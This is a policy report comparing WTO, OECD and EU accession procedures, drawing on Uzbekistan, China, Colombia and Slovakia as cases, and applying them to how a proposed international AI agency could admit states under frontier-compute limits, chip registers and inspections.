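A country with no frontier developer gives up little at first by promising not to develop frontier AI. Its companies could still use existing models and train small ones. If it has no national AI champion, it also has no investors or engineers to lobby against the agreement. It is much harder to cancel a project that already has foreign suppliers and waiting customers, as Argentina had to do, which is a good reason to ask for the promise early.

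The option to develop frontier AI could become more valuable. A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model today might be able to afford an equally capable one in a few years as training gets cheaper. It may want a model that works well in its own languages, or one that a foreign government cannot switch off. If it has promised never to train models above the limit, it will depend on other countries for them.

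The United States would give up a lead over China that Finke puts at about seven months. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A limit on both countries would prevent this, and would also spare both the risk of an AI that nobody can control. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would mainly see the loss of new medicines, economic growth and military advantage. It might also doubt that inspectors could find a secret project in time.

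Even a limit that binds everyone could create two classes of state. Neither MIRI draft would require members to delete models they trained before the agreement. The United States and China would keep theirs, while a country that had none could not legally train an equally capable one unless the agency raised the limit or granted an exception. The agreement's starting date would work much like the NPT's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states.

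Miotti's draft is more even-handed because it also bans the possession and use of models above 10²⁴ FLOP. But this ban would require the leading states to give up far more, and nobody could fully enforce it, because anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 and inspectors could not find every copy.

### Paying for restraint

If the leading states keep their large models, the obvious way to compensate other members is to let them use those models. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, or cash. Each country could choose what it needed.

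Offering access in return for a member's promise is fairly safe, because the supplier can cut off a member that breaks it. But a member that keeps its promise could also lose access, as customers who had done nothing wrong did in the US suspension of Fable 5. A member would be better protected if it had contracts with both American and Chinese suppliers, or if another member had to provide a substitute. Having its own copy of the model would protect it most, but the supplier could not take that copy back. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the models and chips it had received.

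Giving a state chips in return for giving up frontier AI development is especially risky. Suppose a country receives 10,000 H100s to run hospital and government services. If it expelled the inspectors and used all the chips at full speed for training, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Space rockets pose the same problem, but a state could convert chips much faster. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, but a country that already had the chips in a working data centre would not have to build one.

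It would be safer to keep most of the computing capacity in monitored data centres in several member countries and guarantee the recipient a share. The recipient would have to trust the hosts, but no single host could cut off its whole supply. MIRI's website draft would let members buy chips under monitoring, but it calls for more caution with the machines that make chips, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

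A reward for joining also loses its value if states can get it without joining. In January 2025 the United States relaxed its 1993 missile policy to allow more exports to selected partners, apparently including the space programmes of some countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. AI suppliers would be similarly tempted to sell to friendly governments that had made no commitments.

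Security guarantees would appeal most to states that see frontier AI as protection against a stronger neighbour. Since Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, few of these states would accept a similar promise alone. A defence treaty backed by troops stationed in the country is more credible, but even that may not restrain a state for long. South Korea had both from the United States and still pressed for longer-range missiles. A guarantor is also unlikely to risk war for a country just because it agreed not to train large models.

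Both sides could reduce their risk by exchanging smaller commitments over time. A state might renounce large training runs for five years in return for model access each year, and could leave if the access stopped. Finke also favours a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. With a fixed term, states without frontier developers would keep the leverage that the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995. But developers might spend the last year preparing to train the largest model they could as soon as the limit expired.

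An agency could reasonably require every new member to accept a common limit on frontier AI development on joining, if the leading states were already under the same limit and shared their existing models. A limit for newcomers alone would be much harder to justify, since the most capable developers could continue. The United States and China would need a different arrangement, because neither needs the other's models or would rely on the other's security guarantees. Each could mainly offer to stop its large training runs when the other did, and to let inspectors confirm that it had stopped.

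## How does the World Trade Organization negotiate terms with each newcomer?

One set of entry conditions may not suit both a country with a single university computing cluster and a country that makes advanced chips. An AI agency could negotiate with each applicant separately, as the WTO does under Article XII of its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994. Because that article leaves the terms open, an applicant learns what membership will require only by negotiating.

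Article XII also allows any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy to join, even if it is not a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002 under the name Chinese Taipei, three weeks after China. An AI agency with a similar clause could give Taiwan a vote without deciding whether it is a state.

### From application to membership

When a government applies, the WTO's members set up a working party, a committee that examines only that applicant. Any member may sit on it. The applicant submits a memorandum on its foreign trade regime, which describes its tariffs, taxes, customs procedures, subsidies, state-owned companies and other policies that affect trade.

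Members reply with written questions, and the answers usually prompt more. Uzbekistan answered over 400 questions and supplied more than 30 documents for its working party's two meetings in 2026, according to *JSTga aʼzo böliş* (2026), a report by the national news agency, UZA. The country received over 150 written questions after the second meeting, in July, according to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026).

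Meanwhile, the applicant bargains over market access with each interested member separately. A member that exports machine tools will ask for a lower tariff on machine tools, and one with large banks will ask for permission to open branches. By October 2026 Uzbekistan had finished these talks with 33 members.

The secretariat then combines all the deals into one schedule for goods and one for services. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a member must generally offer every other member the best terms it offers any of them. The newcomer's maximum tariff on a product, called its bound tariff, is therefore:

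bound tariff = lowest rate agreed with any member

If an applicant agrees to a tariff on machine tools of 10% with Japan, 8% with Brazil and 6% with the European Union, every member's exporters get the 6% rate. One determined negotiator can therefore lower a tariff for everybody. *The Role of MFN in WTO Accession* (2020) describes these bilateral talks as a substantial part of China's accession. China concluded the last of them, with Mexico, in September 2001, the same month the working party settled China's terms.

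The working party also writes a report on the applicant's laws. Most of it records facts and members' concerns, but its "commitment paragraphs" contain binding promises. Uzbekistan had agreed on nine of these by October and was still negotiating others on state-owned companies, pricing and subsidies.

China also wanted the farm subsidy allowance that WTO rules give developing countries. These countries can generally spend up to 10% of the value of production on subsidies that would otherwise count towards a limit, while developed countries can spend 5%. China had to settle for 8.5% when it joined, so applicants cannot assume they will get the allowance in the general rules.

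The last document is the protocol of accession, a short treaty that makes the promises and schedules binding. The Marrakesh Agreement lets two-thirds of the members approve it, but in practice any one member can block an applicant, as The New Arab's *Comoros becomes 165th member of the World Trade Organisation* points out. Georgia, for example, held up Russia for years. After approval, the applicant ratifies the package at home. It becomes a member 30 days after notifying the WTO of the ratification, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

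Instead of blocking a newcomer, a WTO member can refuse to apply the WTO agreements to it. Under Article XIII, the member must announce this before the newcomer's accession is approved, as Turkey did with Armenia. Two hostile members of an AI agency could use a similar clause to avoid selling each other chips. The clause would help less with inspections, because inspectors would work for all the members.

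### How long it takes

The WTO measures the length of an accession from the day members set up the working party. The table uses the same starting point, with waiting times up to December 2026 for the three applicants that have not joined:

| Applicant | Working party set up | Joined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz Republic | 1996 | 1998 | 2 years 8 months |
| Timor-Leste | 2016 | 2024 | 7 years 8 months |
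| China | 1987 | 2001 | 14 years 9 months |
| Russia | 1993 | 2012 | 19 years 1 month |
| Seychelles | 1995 | 2015 | 19 years 9 months |
| Kazakhstan | 1996 | 2015 | 19 years 9 months |
| Ethiopia | 2003 | Pending | Nearly 24 years |
| Uzbekistan | 1994 | Pending | About 32 years |
| Algeria | 1987 | Pending | Over 39 years |

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts 38 accessions since the WTO opened in 1995, and they took about ten and a half years on average. The latest members, Comoros and Timor-Leste, joined in August 2024 and were the first since 2016. They brought the membership to 166, and it was still 166 in March 2026, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *China Round Table looks at benefits of World Trade Organization (WTO) accession*.

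This average leaves out applicants that have not finished joining. UNCTAD counts 22 of them, and they have been waiting 19.5 years on average, so a new applicant would be optimistic to expect membership within ten years.

Accessions also seem to have become slower. The first ten countries to join took an average of five years and seven months, while the ten that joined between May 2012 and July 2016 averaged 15 years. This comparison exaggerates the change, because many of the later group had applied in the 1990s and joined late because their talks were slow. Liberia, also in the later group, applied in 2007 and took under nine years.

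Some of the delay comes from the applicants themselves. Uzbekistan's talks stopped for 15 years before resuming in July 2020 (WTO, 2026), and the country still has laws to pass. Seven Arab applicants have been in the process for an average of 18 years or more. A report described by IPS News attributes this partly to weak institutions and political instability. Some of the talks have also been inactive for long periods.

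Even an eager applicant can miss its target date for joining. Ethiopia had committed to finishing its accession by 2026, according to ENA's *WTO Director-General Praises Ethiopia’s Progress in Accession Talks* (2026). But the WTO reported that Ethiopia's market-access talks were still unfinished in November and that members had until 8 December to send more questions. Ethiopia will almost certainly not be a member by the end of the year.

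### What China accepted

Obligations that go beyond what the general WTO agreements ask of members are called WTO-plus commitments. China's 2001 protocol is the best-known example. Other members worried that state-owned banks and companies would let Chinese factories sell at prices no private competitor could match, and they wrote special rules to protect themselves:

| Subject | General WTO rule | China's protocol | Duration |
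|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping | Normally compare the export price with the price in the exporter's home market | Importing countries could use other prices or costs unless Chinese producers proved that market conditions prevailed in their industry | 15 years, though members dispute what expired |
| Import surges | Restrict imports from all countries, after proof of serious injury | Restrict Chinese goods alone, after proof of a lesser injury | 12 years |
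| Policy reviews | Every two to six years at the time, depending on the member's share of trade | Every year for eight years, then a final review | Up to 10 years |
| Export duties | Generally allowed | Banned, except on 84 listed products up to a maximum rate | Permanent |

The dumping rule had the largest everyday effect. A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its "normal value", usually the price at home. The importing country can then charge an extra duty up to the dumping margin:

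dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

Suppose a Chinese factory sells a chair for $48 at home and $50 abroad. Under the usual method, this is not dumping, because the export price is higher than the home price. But an investigator who treats China as a non-market economy can ignore the $48 and estimate what the chair would cost to make in, say, Turkey. If the estimate is $75, the dumping margin is 50%, and the importing country can add a 50% duty.

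The negotiators had agreed that part of this rule would expire in December 2016 but had not made clear what would happen afterward. China argued that members then had to use Chinese prices, but the United States and the European Union disagreed. China brought a case against the EU but suspended it in 2019, and it lapsed without a ruling.

The rule on import surges is called a special safeguard. (In trade law, a safeguard is a temporary restriction on imports, unrelated to nuclear inspection.) In 2009 the United States used this rule to put an extra tariff on Chinese tyres, starting at 35% and falling to 25% in the third year. Under the ordinary rules, it would have had to prove serious injury to its tyre industry and restrict tyres from other countries too. China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost, both initially and on appeal.

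### Two disputes over exports

China's promise on export duties is the clearest example of how much stricter a newcomer's terms can be than the general rules. Those rules ban most export quotas but let a member tax its exports at any rate, unless it has promised otherwise. Argentina, a founding member, has taxed soybean exports for years.

In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico complained about Chinese export duties and quotas on raw materials including bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. These restrictions made the materials scarcer and more expensive for foreign factories than for Chinese ones. China defended some of its duties under the WTO's general exceptions, which allow members to break trade rules for purposes such as protecting health or conserving natural resources.

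The WTO's appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, rejected this defence in January 2012. The clause in China's protocol allowed duties on the listed products and certain customs charges but did not mention the general exceptions, so the tribunal concluded that China could not use those exceptions to justify a forbidden export duty. A founding member would not have needed an exception, because imposing the duty would not have broken any rule.

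China lost a similar case in 2014 over rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), tungsten and molybdenum. One of the three panelists thought the general exceptions should be available, but the other two followed the earlier ruling. China ended its export quotas on these materials at the start of 2015 and its export duties that May.

Only the duties show the effect of WTO-plus terms. The quotas broke a rule that applies to every member, and China could invoke the exceptions to defend the quotas, though it failed to meet the conditions. China's special promise also did not permanently secure the supply of rare earths. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, citing national security.

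### Who gets hard terms

Most applicants have made WTO-plus commitments, but some have had to concede far more than others. In *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, Pelc (2011) examined the tariff promises of 18 recent entrants, using the roughly 5,000 product categories of the six-digit customs classification. To isolate the effect of bargaining, he controlled for the applicant's existing protection on each product and for other features of the country.

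He found that applicants with more valuable markets had to open them further. In ordinary trade talks, a country with a large market has an advantage because it can demand something in return for access. In accession talks, the applicant makes nearly all the concessions, so a large market gives members' exporters more to ask for.

Middle-income countries received the strictest terms and had to make the greatest relative changes. Pelc argues that members demand less of the poorest applicants because of WTO norms of restraint, while the richest applicants have the most skilled negotiators. Members apparently did not set terms based only on whose trade policy most needed reform.

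The finding about middle-income countries is less certain than it may seem from the number of products. Eighteen countries with 5,000 products each could provide up to 90,000 observations, but a few unusual applicants among the 18 could still have a large effect on the pattern.

Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, used data on working party membership since 1968 to study which WTO members choose to take part. He expected a member to join an applicant's working party if trade with the applicant made up a large share of the member's income, or if the two countries exported similar goods to the same markets. He expected members that already had a trade agreement with the applicant to be less interested, since they had less to gain from new terms.

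Neumayer argues that members join working parties so that they can extract concessions or delay a competitor's entry. But his data only show which members join, and a country might join just because it trades heavily with the applicant and wants to know the applicant's rules. Pelc's evidence on tariffs supports the claim about concessions. Deliberate delay is harder to prove, because a government can slow a rival's entry simply by asking more questions about the rival's laws.

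A country's terms also depended on how it joined. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) reports that some governments joined the trading system within days and without opening their markets, while others needed more than a decade of reform. Many of the quick entrants were former colonies that joined the WTO's predecessor under a special rule for newly independent states. Two members with similar economies can therefore have very different obligations, depending on when each became independent or applied.

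### What this would mean for AI

Negotiated terms could fit each state's position in the AI industry. Taiwan might promise to report every foreign sale of advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centres, might admit resident inspectors and identify the foreign companies that rent its computers. Kenya might file a short register and agree to notify the agency before importing a large shipment of chips. A single treaty text for all three would either burden Kenya or require too little of the others.

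The same freedom would let members make demands that have nothing to do with safety. An American negotiator might ask the United Arab Emirates to buy American cloud services, and a Chinese negotiator might ask another applicant for access to its minerals. If Pelc's findings also applied to the agency, the applicants with the most valuable markets would face the most demands, even if their AI projects were harmless. The founders could limit this by listing in the treaty the subjects that negotiators may raise, such as chips, training runs, inspections and export controls.

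A most-favoured-nation rule would only partly discourage members from holding up applications to win commercial concessions. Each member would gain less from doing so if any concession went to all members automatically, but large exporters would still gain the most, as they do in the WTO. Most safety promises need no such rule, because an inspected data centre is safer for everyone.

The members of an AI agency might also write a presumption like the one about Chinese prices, under which a closed data centre in a secretive country would be assumed to be running a forbidden training project unless its operator proved otherwise. This might be reasonable where inspectors have little other evidence, but the country would resent the presumption if it did not also apply to American data centres. The protocol would need to state when the presumption ended and what standard of proof replaced it.

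The rulings on export duties point to another drafting problem. Suppose an AI treaty limits large clusters but makes an exception for medical research, and a newcomer's protocol separately caps that state at 5,000 chips. If the protocol does not mention the exception, a tribunal could decide that the newcomer's hospitals cannot use it, even though hospitals in founding states can. One sentence applying the treaty's exceptions to every protocol would prevent this.

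Delay would be the most serious fault of the WTO model. If the computing power used to train frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a millionfold during a ten-year accession. Even in the 2 years and 8 months that the Kyrgyz Republic took to join, it would grow about fortyfold, so negotiators would have to revise any threshold they had set at the start.

A slow accession also harms different parties in trade and in AI. Ethiopia can still trade while it waits, though on less secure terms, so the delay mostly hurts Ethiopia. If a country with large data centres spent ten years negotiating with an AI agency, it could train dangerous models throughout, and the members would bear much of the risk.

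The agency would also have less leverage than the WTO, whose members account for about 98% of world trade, according to CAREC (2020), a Central Asian economic cooperation programme. WTO (2015) infers from the steady growth in membership that the "cost of exclusion" outweighs the "cost of joining". China accepted harsh terms because it wanted secure access to foreign markets. A young AI agency would want China to join more than China wanted to, so imposing anything like the 2001 protocol would be very hard.

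The agency could still negotiate with each applicant, but only over practical details, such as which sites inspectors visit and how often. The treaty would fix the main duties for everyone, and applicants would accept them on entry. If the talks had not finished within, say, six months, standard terms would apply until they did. An applicant with unusual needs could still obtain different terms, but neither it nor a commercial rival could gain much by stalling.

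## How does the OECD review a candidate, committee by committee?

The OECD reviews every candidate against its existing standards. It had about 250 legal instruments when Colombia applied, and it assigns each one to a committee of officials who specialise in its subject. An AI agency could divide the work the same way, because few people can judge both a chip register and a criminal statute.

### From first approach to invitation

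The OECD's governing Council, made up of member states' ambassadors, first decides whether to open talks. The OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) keeps four criteria from 2004. A candidate should be like-minded and a significant player, its membership should benefit both sides, and the Council should weigh "global considerations", meaning the overall balance of the membership.

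These criteria are vague, so the framework adds evidence that the OECD's staff can check, such as whether the country follows the OECD's corporate governance principles, has completed at least one peer review, and supplies data for a major OECD publication. The Council can still refuse a country that has done all this.

If the Council opens talks, it adopts an accession roadmap, which lists what the committees will review. It can suspend the process at any point, as it did with Russia in 2014. In the roadmap for Indonesia, OECD (2024) names 26 committees, covering subjects from bribery to shipbuilding. The review then works as follows:

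1. Indonesia submits an initial memorandum, in which it assesses its own laws and practices against every instrument that applies to all members.
2. The OECD's staff gather more information and write background reports for the committees.
3. Each committee questions Indonesian officials, sometimes over several rounds, and can also meet without them.
4. The committee's chair may write to Indonesia with the problems it has found and the changes it recommends.
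5. The committee decides which reforms Indonesia must adopt before the review can end. Once satisfied, it adopts a formal opinion.
6. The Council receives all the opinions together and decides unanimously whether to invite Indonesia to join.

The fifth step gives the committees their power. Indonesia can reject a recommendation, but if the committee considers the reform essential, it can withhold its opinion and the Council will not receive the package.

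### Accept, delay, reserve or reject

OECD's *Feuille de route pour l'adhésion du Costa Rica à la Convention* (2015) allowed Costa Rica to take one of four positions on each instrument. An AI agency could offer similar choices:

| Position | What Costa Rica had to provide | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | An assessment of its own laws | The country already registers its large clusters |
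| Accept by a date | Reasons, a reasonable deadline and a detailed plan | Outside testing will start once parliament passes a law next spring |
| Accept with a reservation or observation | A clear justification | Inspectors may count chips in military data centres but not see what they run |
| Reject | A clear justification | The country refuses to restrict research on training methods |

The OECD warned Costa Rica that rejecting instruments or entering reservations to them could affect the Council's final decision. It has since become stricter. Indonesia's roadmap gives it no option to reject an instrument, and allows reservations only where they fit existing members' practice. Indonesia can propose a schedule for reforms, but it must adopt all the essential ones before the process ends.

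An AI agency could reasonably accept a later date for hiring and training a regulator's staff. It should be much less willing to delay the chip register, because other members would not know what the country could build in the meantime.

### Colombia, 2013 to 2020

The Council opened talks with Colombia in May 2013 and adopted its roadmap that September. Colombia submitted its initial memorandum in March 2014, according to the OECD, and 23 committees then reviewed the country.

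The competition committee agreed to publish OECD's *Colombia Assessment of Competition Law and Policy* (2016), a background report by OECD staff, before the accession process ended. This let Colombian companies and journalists read about problems in their country's competition law while there was still time to argue about them. The committee kept its final judgment for the Council.

During the review, Colombia made companies liable for bribing foreign officials through Law 1778 of 2016, took ministers off the boards of state-owned companies, and adopted new policies on water and chemicals. *Colombia officially joins OECD, becomes 37th member*, published by the American business association USCIB, quotes the OECD's then secretary-general crediting the accession process with these reforms. He had an interest in saying so, but the timing of the bribery law supports him, since Colombia had joined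 the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention before the talks opened but passed the law only during the review.

The labour and trade committees were the last two to require reforms. The labour committee was concerned about informal work and subcontracting, weak enforcement of labour law, limits on collective bargaining, and violence against trade unionists. In the trade review, the United States pressed its own complaints, including one about a rule that made buyers scrap an old truck before registering a new one.

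The Council invited Colombia in May 2018. Colombia's Congress and Constitutional Court then had to approve the agreement, so the country became a member only in April 2020, almost seven years after talks began.

The labour committee did not require Colombia to solve all these problems before joining, but Colombia had to keep reporting afterwards. A government could hardly end violence against trade unionists just by passing a law. The OECD's *Accession to the Organisation* lists separate reports to the labour committee and summaries of Colombia's progress for each year from 2021 to 2023.

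### The candidates in December 2026

The OECD opened talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania in January 2022. It added Indonesia in February 2024 and Thailand that June. The organisation still had 38 members in December 2026, so none of the eight had joined. If Indonesia and Thailand waited as long as Colombia did for an invitation, they would receive one in 2029.

Romania's prime minister said on 7 December that the country had closed 24 of its 25 reviews and that only trade remained, according to AGERPRES's *PM Niculescu* (2026).

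Croatia had planned to join by the end of the year. It has aligned its policies with 272 OECD instruments and finished with 21 of 25 committees, according to *Nova odluka Washingtona, SAD blokirale ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (Ba., 2026). But American opposition has held up the trade committee's vote on Croatia since March 2025. The Croatian government attributes the opposition to the trade dispute between the United States and the European Union, and says Croatia has met all the technical criteria. Even without the American block, Croatia would still have three other committees to finish.

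Bulgaria is in the same position. Its ambassador to the EU said on 30 November that the trade committee was still waiting for American consent for all three EU candidates, according to Večernji list's *Kako je i Hrvatska postala žrtva trgovinskog rata?*.

None of the three can settle this dispute alone, because the European Union sets tariffs for all its members.

### What the reviews ask about AI

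AI is a small part of an OECD review. Indonesia must assess itself against a set of instruments that includes the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. The digital policy committee also considers whether Indonesia has effective policies for the responsible use of digital technologies, "in particular trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania adhered to the recommendation in 2019, before their accession talks began. The Global Partnership on AI also requires adherence, so a candidate can use the same commitment for both bodies. Under the current procedure, a candidate must assess itself even against instruments it already follows, so the committee can ask what the government has done since it signed.

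The recommendation calls for robust, secure and safe AI systems, but it sets no compute threshold and requires no particular test before release. A country could probably satisfy the committee with a sensible national strategy and some guidance for companies, even if no official had the power to stop a dangerous training run.

### Four committees for an AI agency

An AI agency would need fewer committees than the OECD, but each would need more evidence that it could check for itself:

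| Committee | What it would judge | Evidence from the candidate | How reviewers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Whether the register includes every large cluster | Chip register, import and resale records, electricity use | Compare with manufacturers' sales records; visit a sample of sites |
| Model evaluation | Whether developers find and reduce dangerous capabilities | List of large models, including internal ones; test results; incident reports | Repeat some tests with full access to the models |
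| National law | Whether the government can detect and stop violations | Statutes, the regulator's budget and staff, any inspections and penalties | Interview officials and companies; run a practice case |
| Information security | Whether someone could steal models or inspection data | Access rules, staff vetting, records of past breaches | Hire specialists to attempt a break-in |

The compute committee could start with a simple calculation:

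unexplained chips = imports + domestic production − resales abroad − destroyed chips − registered chips

Suppose a country has imported 20,000 H100s and made none. It has resold 1,500 abroad, destroyed 300 and registered 17,000, which leaves 1,200 unexplained. These could be in a hidden data centre, or, if the agency exempted clusters of up to 16 chips, as MIRI proposes, 75 companies could legally hold 16 each. The committee could ask for the importers' customer lists and visit some of the buyers. If there were no lists, it could recommend a law requiring importers to keep them.

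The committees would need to coordinate some of their work. Model evaluators would struggle to tell whether a developer had left a model off its list unless the compute committee told them which data centres had been doing large training runs. The security review should start first, because the other reviews would produce files that a spy or a competitor would want. The agency would need to pass a similar security test before it collected those files.

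A five-year review before entry, like Colombia's, would be far too long for AI. If the agency admitted states first and held back some benefits, it could use the committees' opinions to decide when to release those benefits. A favourable opinion on information security, for example, could let a state see confidential test results.

### Staff, rival reviewers and soft rules

With eight candidates and about 25 committees reviewing each one, the OECD has around 200 separate reviews to complete. It warned in 2009 that its procedure made it hard to admit more than a few members at once. Committees can now limit the number of accession reviews at each meeting. Indonesia must name a contact for every committee, post an official to Paris and pay the OECD's costs in advance. These requirements would be a heavy burden for a small government.

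An AI agency with 150 applicants and four committees would face 600 reviews. If each committee could finish 20 countries a year, the last applicant would wait seven and a half years. The agency could shorten the queue by reserving full reviews for countries with large clusters or frontier developers. If there were 30 such countries, it could finish their reviews in 18 months and briefly check the other countries' chip imports and laws.

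Reviewers may also want things that have little to do with the standards. USCIB, an American business lobby, has listed changes its members want from Brazil, Peru, Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, in areas including agriculture, medicines and tax. Its members are most interested in Brazil because its market is so large. Pelc similarly found that WTO applicants with valuable markets faced greater demands. American delegates can take up USCIB's requests in the reviews, though the requests are not committee decisions and some may match OECD standards.

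The OECD told Peru in 2022, and later Argentina and Indonesia, that bilateral issues "should not be an impediment" to accession. The American block on the three EU candidates suggests that this principle has little effect when a committee needs every member's agreement.

The conflicts of interest could be worse in AI. A Chinese official who reviewed an American developer's security would learn exactly where it was weak, as would an American official who reviewed a Chinese developer's. The agency's own staff should therefore handle the raw evidence and give the committee only their findings. A delegate who objected to a favourable opinion could be required to name the unmet requirement in writing, within perhaps 90 days. This would make it harder to present a trade dispute as a technical problem, though it would not remove political motives.

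Another difficulty is that the OECD relies on recommendations, which do not legally bind its members. A committee can insist that a candidate change its law to match a recommendation before joining. Once the country is a member, it can usually repeal that law without breaking a legal obligation to the OECD, though the OECD can ask for reports and criticise it.

That risk is tolerable for corporate governance, where a bad law usually causes harm slowly and a later government can restore the old one. But if a member of an AI agency stopped testing models, it could allow a dangerous release within months. The treaty itself should therefore contain the main duties, and recommendations should cover only the detailed test methods.

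## How does the European Union use the promise of membership to change candidate states?

The European Union asks more of a candidate than the WTO or the OECD does, and it can do so because it offers more. A new member gets free trade with the whole Union, money from the EU budget and a vote on EU laws, and its citizens can live and work in any other member state. Political scientists call offering a state a benefit on the condition that it first makes specified changes "conditionality".

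### The Copenhagen criteria

The leaders of the member states set the basic conditions at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. According to the conclusions of the European Council (1993), as these summits are known, a candidate needs:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities
- a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union
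- the ability to take on the obligations of membership

EU leaders strengthened the Copenhagen criteria for membership in Madrid in 1995. A candidate must now be able to put EU law into effect as well as adopt it, according to *Accession criteria (Copenhagen criteria)*, a summary in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The 1993 conclusions also call the Union's "capacity to absorb new members" an important consideration, so a country could complete every reform and still have to wait. This capacity depends on whether the existing members can agree on farm subsidies, a budget and voting rules for a larger Union, which a candidate cannot control. Each new member also adds another possible veto on foreign policy and tax. The European Commission, the EU's executive, acknowledged in 2025 that the EU "must also adapt to welcome a larger family".

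An AI agency should publish how many applicants its inspectors can handle each year. Otherwise, a country that waited two years for an inspection would suspect that a rival was behind the delay.

### Chapters, clusters and benchmarks

A candidate must adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law, which the EU divides into 35 chapters for negotiation. The candidate mostly negotiates when it will have to apply these laws, whereas a WTO applicant negotiates what its obligations will be. Poland, for example, won 12 years in which it could restrict sales of farmland to other EU citizens. The acquis now includes the AI Act, so Montenegro will have to apply that law when it joins, although it had no vote on it.

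European Commission's *Enhancing the accession process* (2020) introduced the current method, which groups 33 of the chapters into six clusters and leaves two, on institutions and "other issues", to separate talks:

| Cluster | Chapters | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 5 | Courts, fundamental rights, public procurement |
| Internal market | 9 | Movement of goods and workers, competition |
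| Competitiveness and inclusive growth | 8 | Taxation, customs, research |
| Green agenda and sustainable connectivity | 4 | Energy, transport, climate |
| Resources, agriculture and cohesion | 5 | Farming, fisheries, regional funds |
| External relations | 2 | Trade, foreign and defence policy |

Commission officials first compare the candidate's laws with the acquis, cluster by cluster. The candidate then has to pass tests known as benchmarks:

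1. **Opening benchmarks** come before talks on a cluster. For the two rule-of-law chapters, which cover the courts, fundamental rights, policing and borders, the candidate must produce a roadmap of reforms.
2. **Interim benchmarks** check progress on the rule of law partway through. The candidate cannot close any other chapter until it has met them.
3. **Closing benchmarks** apply to each chapter. Once the candidate has met them, the member states can close the chapter provisionally, but nothing is final until they agree on the whole package.

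The EU opens the fundamentals cluster, which includes judicial reform, first and closes it last, so a candidate has to work on its courts throughout the talks. A parliament can copy a food safety law in a few months, but it takes years to find out whether prosecutors will charge a minister from the governing party and whether judges will convict him. The EU learned this partly from Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007 with much of their judicial reform unfinished.

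If a candidate's reforms stall or its government undoes them, the member states can put talks on hold, reopen closed chapters, cut funds and withdraw market access. The 2020 method protects support for civil society from these cuts, presumably because activists and journalists are not to blame for what their government does. The Commission also suggested using "reverse qualified majority voting" in some serious cases, under which a penalty it proposed would take effect unless a large majority of member states voted against it. That would make it much easier to penalise a candidate than to advance one, which requires every member state to agree.

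An AI agency could order its membership talks the same way, with the chip register taking the role that the courts have in the EU's talks. The agency would not close any other review until inspectors had verified the register, and it could reopen a closed review if the country later bought chips without declaring them.

### When does a government comply?

Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, two political scientists, set out the best-known explanation of how conditionality works in *Governance by Conditionality* (2004). In their external incentives model, a government weighs what it would gain from adopting a rule against what the rule would cost it at home. In its simplest form, the government adopts the rule if:

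reward × chance of receiving it > domestic cost

Meeting the EU's conditions may cost a government money, but it often means giving up power. A government that has survived by controlling judges and television stations could lose the next election if it gave up that control. Reform also becomes harder as the number of people who can block it grows, such as coalition partners or the owners of state-protected companies.

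Suppose a government values EU membership at 10, in whatever unit it uses to compare votes, money and power. The EU wants an independent anti-corruption prosecutor, which would cost the government 3. The reform is the same in each row below:

| Chance of joining if it reforms | Chance if it refuses | Expected gain from reforming | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 8 | Reform |
| 20% | 0% | 2 | Refuse |
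| 80% | 60% | 2 | Refuse |

In the last row, membership is likely, but the government expects to get in even without the prosecutor, so the reform raises its chances by only 20 percentage points. This is why Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that a candidate must expect both to get in if it complies and to stay out if it does not.

They also argue that clear conditions and quick rewards help. Politicians who face an election in three years tend to discount a benefit that is fifteen years away. If the government in the example discounts the future by 10% a year, membership is worth 6.2 to it today if it comes in five years and 2.4 if it comes in fifteen. With an 80% chance of joining, the expected gains are 5.0 and 1.9, and only the first still justifies the prosecutor.

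The model's weakness is that nobody can measure these quantities directly. If a government refuses a reform, a researcher can always say afterwards that the drawbacks must have been too great. A more convincing test is to look for cases where the chance of membership clearly changed and see whether governments changed course too.

### The 2004 enlargement

At the 1993 summit, EU leaders promised that the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe "that so desire shall become members" once they met the conditions. Eight formerly communist countries joined in May 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta, after adopting tens of thousands of pages of EU law.

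Many of these countries wanted democracy and markets anyway, so their success alone is weak evidence of the EU's influence. Slovakia is a better test. Its prime minister in the mid-1990s, Vladimír Mečiar, used the state against his opponents, and in 1997 the Commission found that Slovakia was the only applicant that failed the political criteria. The EU opened talks with the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in 1998 and left Slovakia out. Slovaks could then see that the EU would carry out its threat of exclusion and that their neighbours were moving towards membership.

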